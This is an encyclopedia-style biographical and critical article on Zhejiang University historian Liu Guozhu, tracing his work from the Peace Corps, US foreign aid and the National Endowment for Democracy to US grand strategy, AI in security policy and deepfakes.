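# Liu Guozhu: Zhejiang University historian of US foreign and technology policy

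## Education and academic posts

Liu Guozhu (刘国柱) is a historian of United States foreign relations at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, eastern China. Liu first studied the Peace Corps (和平队), the US government agency that has sent American volunteers to work in developing countries since 1961, and then American aid policy more broadly and US support for democracy abroad. Since 2019 Liu has also published on American strategy after the Cold War and on the role of technology, including artificial intelligence, in the rivalry between the United States and China.

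Liu began in the field of foreign aid, which is the money, goods, expertise or people, such as Peace Corps volunteers, that one government sends to another country for development or political ends. Grand strategy is how a state matches all its resources to its highest security aims over the long term. In *Strategic Inertia and the Development of U.S. Grand Strategy* (2019), Liu and Yang similarly described it as a nation's ability to mobilise its resources for a supreme goal over a long period.

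Technology strategy is a government's plan for leading in chosen technologies and limiting rivals' access to them. Chinese scholars often define it more loosely. *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (Liu Jin, 2024), on the graduated character of the Biden administration's technology strategy towards China, gives the usual definition as the sum of the measures by which a government develops and uses science and technology for the national interest. A country could have a technology strategy in that sense without considering any rival, but the American policies that Liu Guozhu writes about were made with China in mind.

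An interest in the means of foreign policy connects Liu's work on aid with the later work on technology, although this is an inference from the published work and not Liu's own explanation of the change. Studying the Peace Corps means studying how Washington made volunteers serve its purposes abroad. In *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("Forging a tool of great-power competition"), Yin and Liu (2021) treated the Biden administration's planned technology alliance as a similar, new instrument. They also noted that the alliance was meant to be based on democratic values as well as economic interest. Liu was already familiar with this theme, having written in 2010 about the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private US grant-making body funded mainly by Congress.

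### Degrees and first posts

The fullest account of Liu's career is on Zhejiang University's English staff page. It lists a bachelor's degree from Hebei Normal University in 1988, a master's from Shandong Normal University in 1991 and a doctorate from Nankai University, in Tianjin, in 2004. ("Normal" in a Chinese university's name indicates that it began by training teachers.) The page does not give subjects, thesis titles or supervisors for these degrees.

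Liu returned to Hebei Normal University to teach in July 1991 and stayed until February 2006, becoming a lecturer in 1993, an associate professor in 1998 and a professor in 2001. Liu had a master's degree when promoted to professor and received a doctorate three years later, so at least the last part of the doctoral work must have been done while Liu was already a professor.

The two oldest articles on the staff page, both about the Peace Corps, date from 2002. Liu was already an established professor by then, though the date alone might suggest a doctoral student's first work.

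Zhejiang University also lists Liu, without a rank or title, at what its English text calls the "Institute of International Relational Research" of Nanjing University from September 2004 to June 2007. Liu was still employed in Hebei for the first seventeen months of this period and was at Zhejiang for the remaining sixteen. The overlap is not necessarily an error in the record. Liu seems to have changed main employer directly from Hebei to Zhejiang in February 2006, so Nanjing should not be counted as a step between them.

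### At Zhejiang University

Liu's first post in Hangzhou, in the university's Institute of International Politics, lasted ten months. In December 2006 Liu moved to the Department of History, and the staff page lists that appointment as continuing "to present".

Less than a year after the move, Liu went to California as a visiting scholar at San Diego State University, where he stayed from September 2007 to July 2008. The staff page doesn't give his host department or research topic. Scholars in this field could not count on long stays in the United States. In an interview by Yun (2018), *中国的美国研究现状与未来发展* ("The present state and future development of American studies in China"), Zhu Wenli, a specialist in American politics at Peking University, recalled that Chinese institutions at first had little money to send students and young academics for extended fieldwork. The exchanges they later set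 up with American partners, she said, seldom followed the Chinese side's own research topics. It is not known whether this was also true of Liu's visit.

The word "present" on the staff page may not be current, because the newest publication listed there is the 2010 article on the NED. From that page alone, a reader would think Liu was a historian of aid and cultural diplomacy who had stopped publishing. It lists Liu's research fields as US foreign relations and the history of international relations, and does not mention technology.

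Evidence for the later years comes from the affiliations printed in Liu's journal articles. Liu and Yang (2019) give Liu's affiliation as the School of Humanities at Zhejiang University. The author note in Yin and Liu (2021) describes Liu as a professor at the Center for American Studies (美国研究中心) within that school. Yin Nannan, the first author, was a doctoral student at the same centre. *习近平科技创新思想与中国自主科技创新体系的构建* (Liu 2024), an article on Xi Jinping's ideas about innovation and China's own system of science and technology, lists Liu under the School of History (历史学院).

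These three labels, used over five years, most likely describe much the same job. The 2021 note shows that the centre was part of the school, so an author could name either. The School of History may be the former history department under a new name, in which case the university reorganised and Liu did not move. The notes don't confirm this, but they all list the same employer.

The 2021 note also shows a formal tie between Liu and an American studies centre, which the staff page does not mention. This centre is separate from the Institute of American Studies named on the 2019 article. The institute is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a national research body in Beijing, and employed Liu's co-author, Yang Nan. Liu's connection with it on that article was through Yang.

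Neither the staff page nor the author notes list a directorship, a deanship or a position in a scholarly association. This is weak evidence that Liu held none, because author notes are short and the staff page is old. The latest dated evidence of Liu's employment is the 2024 article, so any description of Liu's current post relies on information about two years old.

### Matching the name to the work

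Researchers usually compile a Chinese scholar's publications from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic journals, which keeps records by author. A search for Liu's name may also return work by other scholars called 刘国柱. The database is also large; a CNKI search in June 2018 found more than 30,000 master's and doctoral theses on American topics completed since 2015, according to a note to the interview by Yun.

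Affiliation is the better guide to authorship, and here it is fairly reliable. The articles of 2019, 2021 and 2024 all list Zhejiang University. Nine years separate the last publication on the staff page from the 2019 article, and one 刘国柱 could in principle have replaced another in that time. But the 2019 article appeared in the humanities and social sciences edition of the *Journal of Zhejiang University*, where the Liu of the staff page had also published on American foreign policy in 2008 and 2010. It is improbable that two people would share the same name, university, specialism and journal.

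Even in English, "Liu (2024)" could refer to either Liu Guozhu or Liu Jin, whose definition of technology strategy appears above. Both published on technology policy that year. Liu Jin was then a doctoral student at Nankai University, where Liu Guozhu had earned a doctorate twenty years earlier.

### American studies in Chinese universities

Liu's moves between an institute of international politics, a history department and an American studies centre make sense because Chinese universities do not confine the study of the United States to one kind of department. Interviewed by Yun, Zhu distinguished a narrow and a wide sense of American studies. In the narrow sense, it is a branch of area and country studies that supplies evidence to people who work on international relations. In the wide sense, it covers any work on the United States in the humanities and social sciences, so it includes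 historians of American cities as well as analysts of the White House.

American studies centres bring some of these people together. The Beijing Foreign Languages Institute opened one in 1979 and Peking University followed in 1980. Fudan University in Shanghai and Sichuan University set up theirs in 1985, and a joint centre of Nanjing University and Johns Hopkins University opened in 1986. (No source connects Liu's Nanjing post with that centre.)

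A centre's place within its university affects who runs it. The first director of Peking University's centre was Qi Wenying, a historian of the United States. In 1998 the university rebuilt the centre around its School of International Studies, under a new director, Yuan Ming. Zhejiang's centre was on the humanities side of the university in 2021, which suited a historian like Liu.

Historians have also moved into such centres and made careers studying current policy. Wu Xinbo, who now directs Fudan University's Center for American Studies, recalls in *Golden Memories of China–U.S. Exchanges* finishing a doctorate in the university's history department in January 1992 and joining the centre the same year. Wu's doctoral supervisor, Wang Xi, had been the centre's founding deputy director, so the history department already had a link to it.

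American history did well in China's history departments after the country's reforms began in 1978. Wang (2009), in *改革开放30年的中国美国史研究* ("Thirty years of research on American history in China"), estimated that mainland scholars had produced several thousand articles and between one and two hundred books. Wang Lixin, who teaches the history of American foreign relations at Peking University, considered this respectable for a field with few specialists and poorly funded publishers. Most work in the 1980s was on political, labour and diplomatic history, but by 2009 there were also strong studies of cities, law, religion and the environment. Liu's work on aid and the Peace Corps belonged to diplomatic history, one of the oldest and best-developed branches of the subject.

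It was also a branch where foreigners had some chance of saying something new. In Wu and Xu (2023), *构建美国研究自主知识体系* ("Building an independent knowledge system for American studies"), a set of short papers from a Fudan roundtable, Xu Yihua recalled a 1984 conference in Bellagio, Italy, on the writing of American history outside the United States. Most participants thought outsiders had an advantage in diplomatic history and the history of bilateral relations, because they stood apart from American political quarrels and from fashionable views of the national past. They also thought poor access to sources and the language barrier put outsiders at a disadvantage. Some thought the realistic standard for such work was general competence with an occasional original idea.

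Outside history departments, work in the field has tended towards policy. Zhu divided the field's history into a founding period from 1978 to 1998, an expansion from 1999 to 2009 and a steadier phase since. Liu's professorship, doctorate, book on the Peace Corps and move to Hangzhou all date from the expansion, and Liu was in some ways typical of that period. Specialist books by single authors were overtaking the earlier team-written surveys, a generation with degrees from Chinese universities was entering the field, and think tanks were opening American sections.

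History's share of attention fell. In *American Studies* (美国研究), which Zhu called the field's core journal, articles on American courts and constitutional politics outnumbered those on history and society in almost every year from 2006 to 2010. Liu published in historical and university journals in those years, and occasionally in a journal of international politics. None of the eight articles on Liu's staff page appeared in *American Studies*, but the 2024 article on innovation did.

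At the Fudan roundtable, Wu Xinbo complained that this emphasis had gone too far. He argued that since the reforms, Chinese scholars had valued practical usefulness and concentrated on American politics, economics, diplomacy and strategy, with much less interest in history, society, culture and race. Wu hoped the balance would shift as area studies became established as a "first-level discipline", a rank that applied economics also holds in China's official classification of academic subjects. Such a shift should benefit historians of the United States. Liu, a historian by training and appointment, has instead moved towards the strategic questions that Wu thought already received plenty of attention.

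Zhu observed that policy demand and official resources had sustained the field's growth, but warned that they could not replace scholarly curiosity and that foreign policy already took up too large a share of the research. The article by Yin and Liu was an interim product of a project under China's national programme for high-end think tanks, so state funding for policy research supported at least part of Liu's work on technology.

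## Research on the Peace Corps, foreign aid and democracy assistance, 2002–2010

Between 2002 and 2010 Liu published a book and at least eight articles on the Peace Corps, foreign aid and democracy assistance. Democracy assistance is funding and training for parties, unions, media and civic groups abroad, with the stated aim of promoting democracy. The titles and dates come from Zhejiang University's staff page. Only the last article, on the National Endowment for Democracy, has an abstract that is easy to find. The other titles show Liu's subjects but not the sources or conclusions.

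### The Peace Corps in the Cold War and after

One of the two articles from 2002, "Review of American Academic Circles' Research into the Peace Corps", appeared in *Historiography Quarterly*. Two subjects of that research were why Washington founded the agency and whether the volunteers did much good. In *Anti-Communism and Idealism*, an undergraduate thesis from Wisconsin, Koerten (2009) noted that many historians credited both motives for the founding, but that nobody had examined how the balance between them changed over time. Assessments of the volunteers' work were often unfavorable. Ye, Liao and Yu (2023), in *How Peace Corps volunteers influence the United States*, cite books from 1978, 1985 and 1997 that found little effect on living standards or economic development in the host countries. All three predate Liu's article, but its title doesn't show whether Liu discussed them.

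The other article of that year, "The Historical Trend of the Peace Corps in the Post Cold War Era", appeared in the journal *World Economics and International Politics*. The subject was topical, as President George W. Bush promised in January 2002 to double the size of the Peace Corps. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, the agency had more than 15,000 volunteers and trainees in 1966, under 5,000 from 1981 to 1989 and 6,600 in 2001.

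The purpose of a bigger Peace Corps was less clear. Rieffel (2003), in *The Peace Corps in a Turbulent World*, wrote that the agency began as a way to win over non-aligned developing countries during the Cold War. Its effect on their economic growth had been too small to measure, mostly because the agency was so small, and Rieffel suspected that it had changed the United States more than the countries it served.

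The Chinese Social Science Press published Liu's book *The New Frontier of the American Culture* in 2005, a year after Liu's doctorate from Nankai. According to its subtitle, the book covers the Peace Corps during the Cold War. "New Frontier" was John F. Kennedy's slogan in the 1960 election campaign, and he founded the Peace Corps the following year. The book may have grown out of Liu's doctoral thesis, but this is a guess. No review of it is readily available in Chinese or English.

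### Aid policy from Truman to Kennedy

Liu also published "From Point Four to the Peace Corps" in the *Journal of Historical Science* in 2005. Its subtitle refers to a transformation in the theory and practice of American aid to developing countries.

President Harry Truman announced the Point Four technical aid programme in January 1949, as the fourth point of his inaugural address. He said that more than half the world's people lived close to misery, and that their poverty threatened richer countries as well as themselves. He argued that America should share its technical knowledge, which was always growing, because its material resources were limited. Nishikawa (2006), in *ポイント・フォー計画の歴史的意義* ("The historical significance of the Point Four programme"), interprets the programme as part of American Cold War strategy and attributes its obscurity today to the outbreak of the Korean War.

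Like Point Four, the Peace Corps sent people to help, but Ye and colleagues point out that it did not restrict recruitment to particular professions. It was therefore more than a continuation of Point Four with younger staff. Two of its three official goals concern mutual understanding between Americans and their hosts, and the third concerns aid.

Niu Ke, another Chinese historian, offered an explanation of what happened between the two programmes in *自由国际主义与第三世界* ("Liberal internationalism and the Third World", 2007). Niu argued that America's post-war liberal internationalism always required some American-led plan for changing poor countries, with aid at its centre. Foreign policy realists held such plans back in the early Cold War. Modernisation theory, social science about how traditional societies become modern, then helped to overcome their resistance and did much to shape policy under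 Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. Liu was not working on a neglected subject, since Niu's article came from a project on American aid to the Third World that China's national social science fund had supported since 2006.

Liu wrote two further articles on the Eisenhower years. "The Adjustment of Foreign Aid Policy During the First Term of the Eisenhower President" appeared in *Nankai Journal* in 2007. The second appeared in *International Relations Review* in 2009, and its title describes a shift from "Trade not Aid" to the "President's Fund for Asia Economic Development".

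Dwight Eisenhower at first favored "trade not aid." In his first State of the Union message, he said that American foreign policy should encourage a hospitable climate abroad for private American investment. Many members of Congress were also reluctant to fund development, because they thought public money should not replace private capital. Yet aid grew significantly under Eisenhower, according to the reference article *Foreign Aid*. The Asian fund he proposed to Congress in 1955 was part of this shift.

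The slogan lasted longer in Latin America. Du Juan (2020), in *大国安全与地区发展的悖论?* ("A paradox of great-power security and regional development?"), describes how Washington built an anti-communist defence system in the region but responded slowly to requests for economic help. This increased friction. When several governments nationalised industries, redistributed land and traded more with the Soviet Union, the United States intervened militarily against some of them and also increased its aid. Du considers the reforms that came with the aid a stopgap, because Washington was too close to local elites to press for real change. Liu may have judged the Asian fund quite differently.

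### Soft power and cultural diplomacy

Liu published two more articles on the Peace Corps in 2008 and 2009, both with titles that refer to influence. "The Peace Corps and the Soft Power of American Diplomacy to the Third World" appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Zhejiang University* for 2008. Soft power is the American political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting others to want what you want through attraction rather than threats or payment. Americans were also applying the term to the Peace Corps. That September, in *Ten Times the Peace Corps*, Quigley and Rieffel (2008) called the agency one of the country's most effective forms of soft power and urged the next president to invest in it to repair America's reputation.

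"The Peace Corps and American Cultural Diplomacy" (2009) is the only piece of Liu's Peace Corps work with an easily traceable citation. Cultural diplomacy means using exchanges of people, ideas and culture to gain goodwill abroad. Ye and colleagues cite the article's first page twice. They first cite it alongside three Western authors to support the claim that Americans often see the Peace Corps as a model of successful cultural diplomacy. They then cite it to report that in 1985 former volunteers made up 10% of the State Department's new recruits, and more than 1,000 of them worked there or at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency.

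These figures suggest that the Peace Corps trained people for the American foreign service, but they do not show whether it made the United States more popular in the host countries. Ye and colleagues report that 93% of more than 11,000 returned volunteers surveyed in 2011 thought their work had improved America's image. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey did not cover the people the volunteers had served. Ye and colleagues give better evidence from the Dominican Republic in 1965, when crowds angry at an American military intervention demanded that the Yankees leave but let the volunteers stay. However, this could equally mean that Dominicans liked the volunteers because they did not associate them with Washington.

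In the same survey, 80% of returned volunteers reported that their service had led them to question US foreign policy. Anyone who describes the Peace Corps as an instrument of the American state has to account for this finding, though a government can fund a programme for its own reasons and still produce critics of its policies.

### The argument about the NED

Liu's last known article from this period, *National Endowment for Democracy and American Democracy Assistance* (2010), also centres on how far public money determines what an organisation does. It examines what kind of body the NED is and whose purposes it serves. The abstract gives the argument but does not identify the documents or grant records behind it.

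Liu started with the NED's origins and money. The Reagan administration established it, and Liu called it a product of the Cold War. It is a non-governmental organisation in name, but most of its funds come from Congress. Its basic work is to promote democracy abroad, mainly through four core institutes:

- the Center for International Private Enterprise, linked to American business
- the American Center for International Labor Solidarity, linked to the trade unions
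- the National Democratic Institute, linked to the Democratic Party
- the International Republican Institute, linked to the Republican Party

The NED also gives money to non-governmental groups in what Liu called "so-called authoritarian and semi-authoritarian countries", to speed up democratisation. "So-called" suggests that Liu did not accept the labels. Liu concluded that the NED's main aim is to export American-style democracy, and that it often intervenes in other countries' internal affairs under the name of a non-governmental organisation. Liu also concluded that, because the NED is really a semi-official agency, it serves American diplomatic and security strategy as well.

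Hardly anyone disputes the facts about the NED's funding and structure. Lowe, then a vice-president of the NED, gives much the same account in the organisation's own history. In the late 1960s the press and public learned that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly funded American voluntary groups to fight the battle of ideas abroad. The Johnson administration decided to end this and recommended an open "public-private mechanism" in its place. West Germany's party foundations, which used public money to help like-minded parties in other countries, later provided a model. President Ronald Reagan took up the idea in a speech to the British Parliament in 1982, and the NED began in November 1983 with a first appropriation of $18 million. By the 2008 financial year Congress was giving it $100 million. The four institutes can receive up to 55% of the grant money, and the rest goes to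 other groups.

The NED depends on Congress for funding, and Congress has come close to closing it. The House of Representatives voted to remove all its money in 1984 and voted 243 to 181 in 1993 to end its authorisation, but the Senate rescued it both times. Still, an organisation can depend on government money without being directed by the government, as a public university can live on state money and still decide what to teach.

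The rules attached to the NED's money do much to connect its dependence to Liu's conclusion about strategy. One of the NED's statutory purposes is to encourage democratic development consistent with both American interests and those of the groups it assists. Since the mid-1980s it has had to consult the State Department before any programme abroad begins. Congress has also voted special sums for particular places, including Poland, Nicaragua, China and Tibet. *Introduction: the Reagan administration and democracy promotion*, a scholarly account of the founding years, likewise describes aid through the NED as a way to seek change "compatible with US interests". So "semi-official" seems a fair description, and Liu could have defended it without examining any grants.

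The claim that the NED *often intervenes* is different because it requires evidence about who received money, what they did with it and how common such cases were. Lowe's history, which is not hostile to the NED, gives two relevant examples. In 1984 the *New York Times* reported that some of the labour institute's money had gone into Panama's presidential election. Later that year the NED adopted a rule against financing candidates' campaigns. In Serbia, the NED supported civic groups that, in Lowe's words, "played a key role" in the electoral breakthrough of autumn 2000, when Slobodan Milošević lost power.

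Lowe presents Serbia as a success, but Liu could use the same facts as an example of intervention. The disagreement is partly about whether it is interference to fund a local movement that already exists and has asked for help. Lowe stresses that the NED responds to requests from democratic groups rather than designing projects and then looking for people to carry them out. On a strict view of sovereignty this makes little difference, since foreign public money still enters a domestic political contest. It matters much more to someone who thinks citizens may seek help abroad when their own government will not allow fair competition. More grant records would show how often such cases occur, but not whether they count as interference.

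### The NED's reply

The NED defends its independence mainly on legal and organisational grounds. By law it is not an agency of the US government. The president does not choose its board, and members who take a post in the executive branch have to leave. The board votes on every project, including those of the four institutes. Lowe treats congressional scrutiny and government audits as proof that the NED is accountable, not that officials run it.

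This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the NED is really a government department, but a weaker one to Liu, who called it semi-official. Lowe also argues that non-governmental status lets the NED help democrats in places where open support from Washington would be diplomatically or politically impossible. In 1995 seven former secretaries of state signed a letter praising this status. But if independence is valuable because it lets the NED do work that American diplomats cannot do themselves, then it also makes the NED useful to American diplomacy. The NED's *Investing in Freedom*, a later introduction to its work, describes the organisation as non-governmental and as acting "on behalf of the United States", and Liu's article helps explain how these could both be true.

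Lowe's response to the charge of interference is weaker. He attributes the charge to opponents on the far left and reports that their numbers have fallen, which does not answer the argument. He also overlooks foreign governments. In *The U.S. Democracy Project*, an article in the American magazine *The National Interest*, Smith observed that these governments in particular saw the NED as a cover for American interests. Smith thought the NED could not escape being a "quasi arm" of the US government, however independent it really was.

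### The Chinese foreign ministry's paper and the events of 2025

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since made a much harsher case against the NED. In *The National Endowment for Democracy* (2024), it called the NED the US government's "white gloves", meaning a respectable cover for dirty work. Like Liu, the ministry says that Congress funds the NED ($315 million in the 2023 financial year) and that it interferes under a non-governmental name. Like Lowe, the ministry mentions that the NED must consult the State Department. It also accuses the NED of carrying out CIA covert operations and instigating "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that overthrew several post-Soviet governments. Neither charge appears in Liu's abstract. The similarities do not show that the ministry used Liu's work, because the funding was public and the complaint was old.

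The ministry tries to name recipients and amounts, as a charge of intervention requires, but the quality of its evidence varies. It reports that the Philippine news site Rappler received $786,000 between 2017 and 2021, and cites the NED's own website, where a reader could check the figure. It gives no source for the $5–6 million a year that it says went to the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation. It also claims that the NED gave the Ukrainian opposition $65 million during the Orange Revolution of 2004. Lowe puts the NED's entire core budget at just under $40 million before its increase in 2005, with a little over $10 million in special funds in 2003. The Ukrainian figure is therefore very hard to believe if it covers only NED grants.

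The ministry also defines interference very broadly, including articles on Indian democracy in a journal the NED sponsors and an interview in which the NED's president expressed concern about Nigeria's election. If criticism counts as interference, "often intervenes" is easy to prove but means much less. Liu's version of the claim needs a narrower definition to be interesting, and grants to political groups are the obvious evidence to examine.

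In 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling much of the American aid system. In March it released plans to cut USAID from more than 10,000 staff to 15, as McVety recounts in *The Birth and Death of USAID*. It also withheld money that Congress had appropriated for the NED. The NED sued in March, and in August a federal judge ordered the administration to stop withholding the funds. The episode supports Liu's view that the NED depended on public money. But the NED was also independent enough to sue the government, and its dispute was with the executive branch, whose diplomacy it was supposed to serve.

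## From US grand strategy to technology and AI, 2019 onward

In 2019 Liu and Yang Nan published an article explaining why American strategy had changed so little since the Cold War. Liu's first known article on artificial intelligence appeared in 2020, followed by articles on digital rivalry and deepfakes in 2022. The 2019 article has a full English abstract. The best public evidence for the content of the 2020 and 2022 articles is a few sentences on each from later Chinese scholars who quote or cite them.

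### Strategic inertia

Strategic inertia is the tendency of a government to keep an existing strategy after the reasons for it have weakened. Liu and Yang began with the strategy itself. Soon after the Cold War, they argued, Washington set out to preserve its "primacy", or unmatched power, and to build and lead a liberal international order. In their account the strategy had five pillars:

- defending the homeland
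- maintaining the balance of power
- punishing "rogue states"
- establishing a democratic peace
- helping allies overseas

"Democratic peace" is the theory that democracies rarely fight each other, which implies that more democracies abroad would make America safer. A balance of power normally stops any one state from dominating, so maintaining one is hard to reconcile with primacy. Perhaps Liu and Yang meant a balance among the other powers in regions such as Europe and East Asia, which would leave the United States dominant.

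Liu and Yang accepted that primacy served American interests in the short term but argued that, in the long run, relying on it created "path dependence", in which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. They named three causes within government organisations. The first and least clear, "commitment to compliance", seems to mean that officials feel bound by existing commitments. The second is that officials' beliefs harden. The third is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people with limited time and information settle for an acceptable option rather than the best one. A new president can replace officials whose beliefs have hardened, but the replacements will inherit the same commitments and have just as little time.

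In Liu and Yang's account, inertia formed and deepened under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Many critics warned of its effects under George W. Bush, but his administration generally ignored the warnings. Barack Obama recognised the problem early in his first term but made only limited reforms. By the time Donald Trump took office, overcoming inertia was one of his main political tasks. His reforms met many obstacles, and Liu and Yang did not know whether he would keep trying.

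This may not be inertia, since presidents may have kept primacy because they wanted it or because it worked. Liu and Yang compared official documents with what the United States did. A gap between the two could come from inertia, but also from opposition in Congress, pressure from allies or a document that nobody took seriously. Better evidence would be a president who decided that primacy no longer served the country, ordered a change and failed to get it. Obama comes closest in their account, but a president can recognise a habit, think it over and still decide to keep most of it.

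The sources probably make this harder to settle. Liu and Yang used declassified archives, government publications, news reports and think-tank papers. Of these, the archives are most likely to show which options officials considered and rejected. But few internal records from the Obama and Trump years could have been open by 2019, so the evidence is probably thinnest for the two presidents who supposedly tried to change course.

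Trump's 2017 strategy document suggests choice rather than inertia. In it, his administration said it would not impose American values on other countries, as Qiu Jing (2023) notes in *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视* ("US–China competition over values in the digital age"). But it also said that America must keep overwhelming military superiority, according to Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The turn to AI in US military strategy and its effects"). Trump therefore weakened the democracy pillar of US strategy while reaffirming primacy. Joe Biden went back to promoting American values abroad. Strategic inertia could explain this, but Biden may simply have believed in the old strategy. Testing each pillar for inertia separately would be more informative than testing the strategy as a whole.

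Liu and Yang described their article as the first to apply the theory of strategic inertia to American grand strategy after the Cold War. This is true, if at all, only in a narrow sense, because Patrick Porter had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Why America's Grand Strategy Has Not Changed* (2018), published in *International Security*. Porter argued that power and habit kept the United States committed to primacy. The country had the means to pursue it, and the foreign policy establishment treated it as common sense, which made alternatives hard to consider. He used Clinton and Trump as test cases.

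Liu and Yang asked the same question as Porter about the same period, and much of their answer is the same. They added terms from the study of organisations and an account that covers every president from George H. W. Bush to Trump. Porter's version deals better with the problem of choice because it lets habit and power work together, so officials may sincerely prefer primacy and also never seriously examine the alternatives.

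### AI in American security thinking

Liu's work turned to technology within a year. In the second issue of *国际安全研究* (*Journal of International Security Studies*) for 2020, Liu and Yin Nannan published an article whose title translates as "A new perspective in American perceptions of national security: artificial intelligence and national security". Judging by the title, the article is about American views of AI and national security, which Liu and Yin may not share.

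Liu Shengxiang and Li cite Liu and Yin's study among those that stress how AI can add to American power and "threaten" (their quotation marks) America's competitors. By this description, Liu and Yin covered AI both as a security question and as part of a rivalry. But the same footnote lists two other works, so it is weak evidence of what Liu and Yin emphasised.

American institutions had already written a lot about the subject, and by 2020 the "new perspective" was official American policy. In 2017 Harvard University and an American intelligence research agency published a report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a phrase Liu and Yin also used in their subtitle. In February 2019 the US Defense Department warned that Chinese and Russian investment in AI could erode America's technological and operational advantages.

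An unchanging strategy and a new way of thinking about security fit together if primacy is the fixed aim and AI is a new means to it. Liu Guozhu may not have seen the connection this way, but Liu Shengxiang and Li's account of military policy supports it. They describe a long American tradition of relying on technology to win wars, and they follow its latest form through three administrations. Obama's defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an innovation initiative in November 2014. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Trump in June 2018 and merged it into a larger office under Biden in June 2022.

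In September 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also announced more than $2 billion for AI over several years, covering over 50 projects. This is a difficulty for the inertia argument, because reorganising the defence department and funding new research to stay ahead looks more like commitment to primacy than drift. Liu and Yang could still reply that officials rarely asked whether primacy was worth the effort.

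Yin and Liu's 2021 article on the Biden administration's planned technology alliance dealt with policy more directly. Qiu describes what Washington did next. In September 2021 the United States and the European Union set up a trade and technology council with ten working groups on subjects including supply chains and export controls. That December the United States joined Australia, Denmark and Norway in an initiative to keep technology from those who would use it for serious human rights abuses. In March 2022 it proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

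Washington therefore ended up with several overlapping groups instead of one alliance. Yin and Liu were right to take the plans seriously as a tool of competition with China, but countries may also join such groups for other reasons. A government worried about its chip supply, for example, has a reason to cooperate with Taiwan whatever it thinks of Beijing.

### The "digital authoritarianism" label

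Liu's article on "digital authoritarianism" appeared in the second issue of *American Studies* for 2022. American critics use this term for governments, especially China's, that watch, censor and control people with digital technology. Liu's title puts the term in quotation marks, calls it a theory or line of argument (论) and links it to great-power competition. This suggests that Liu was examining an American argument without accepting the label, much as in the 2010 article on the NED.

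Qiu summarises four American charges against China. The first is that the government censors and manipulates information online. The second, for which Qiu cites Liu's article, is that China rejects the open internet that Washington promotes, so foreign platforms cannot operate there. The third is that China exports surveillance technology to developing countries and trains people to use it. The fourth is that the growth of Chinese apps such as TikTok threatens security and rights in Western countries. Liu was describing an American complaint, and the citation does not show whether Liu thought it fair.

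Qiu thinks the label gives Washington moral cover for containing Chinese technology, for example through export controls and by excluding Chinese suppliers from 5G networks. Given the title, Liu may well have thought the same, but Qiu does not attribute this view to Liu.

Even if Qiu is right about Washington's motives, and American politicians exaggerate Chinese surveillance because they fear Chinese competition, there could still be a great deal of it. Qiu accepts that Chinese cities use smart cameras to manage public spaces and that the authorities used large data sets to trace infections during the Covid-19 pandemic. Qiu defends these uses as effective and popular, while acknowledging that they require collecting a lot of personal data. Qiu also accuses the United States of double standards, citing its own PRISM surveillance programme and its mild response when India cut off internet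 access in Kashmir.

None of the Chinese replies that Qiu lists addresses the complaint about foreign platforms. One possible reply is that Washington also restricts them, as in Trump's orders banning transactions with TikTok and WeChat, which Qiu mentions in a different context. That would be a good answer to the charge that only China closes its market, but it would not show that China's market is open.

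### Deepfakes and the trust deficit

In the third issue of *国际安全研究* for 2022, Liu published an article on deepfakes, which are images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. According to its subtitle, the article takes the perspective of the "overall national security concept", Xi Jinping's doctrine that national security includes politics, society, culture and technology as well as military defence. Liu was therefore assessing a danger from China's official standpoint, not describing how Americans saw one.

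It is also the technology article for which Liu's own view is easiest to find. Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi (2025), in *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* ("Deepfakes and the new age of images in international politics"), quote Liu's overall judgement that deepfakes made already tense relations between great powers more complicated and, in particular, worsened an existing "trust deficit" in the international system. Liu's article treated AI mainly as a security risk that rivalry between states made harder to manage.

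Zhang and Xiao quote another, more partisan passage, in which Liu wrote that Western media had produced many false reports, including deepfakes, to smear the Chinese government's policies in Xinjiang. The United States accuses China of serious abuses against Uyghurs there. Zhang and Xiao also cite Liu for the claim that American and British media had used deepfake videos to express discontent with Hong Kong's government and police.

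They do not name a video, an outlet or a date for either claim, though they do for other cases. They report, for example, that in March 2022 hackers broadcast on Ukrainian television a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing surrender, and that the website of the Russian broadcaster RT made a deepfake parody of Trump in September 2020. Liu's article may identify the videos. If it does not, there is little reason to believe the accusation. The wording on Xinjiang is also loose, because a single deepfake among many ordinary news reports would make it literally true without showing that the other reports were false.

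Zhang and Xiao include Liu among scholars who focus on the harm deepfakes do. They think this literature overlooks good uses of the technology and fails to distinguish the technology from the images people make with it. They also object that it treats deepfakes as disinformation, although many are clearly labelled and some convey true information. One of their examples is a 2019 anti-malaria charity appeal in which David Beckham seemed to speak nine languages.

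This is a fair warning about any study that starts from national security, since such a study naturally focuses on harmful cases. But Liu was judging the overall effect, and a few useful deepfakes do not refute that judgement. It was also milder than some of the views that Zhang and Xiao quote, such as the warning by scholars at Tsinghua University that a deepfake could be the "last straw" that starts a war.

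People quickly exposed the fake Zelensky video, and successful, high-profile deepfake attacks have been rare. This counts heavily against the Tsinghua scholars' warning but less against Liu's, because fakes can reduce trust even when few people believe them. Zhang and Xiao cite a study in which European internet users worried that they could no longer believe any information about the war in Ukraine. They also cite research in which viewers thought worse of a politician after watching a clip they knew was a deepfake. People can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

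This evidence supports Liu on public trust more than on trust between great powers. Voters may stop believing what they see online while diplomats keep relying on private channels and their own intelligence services. To show that deepfakes had worsened relations between states, Liu would need cases in which deepfakes made one government trust another less.

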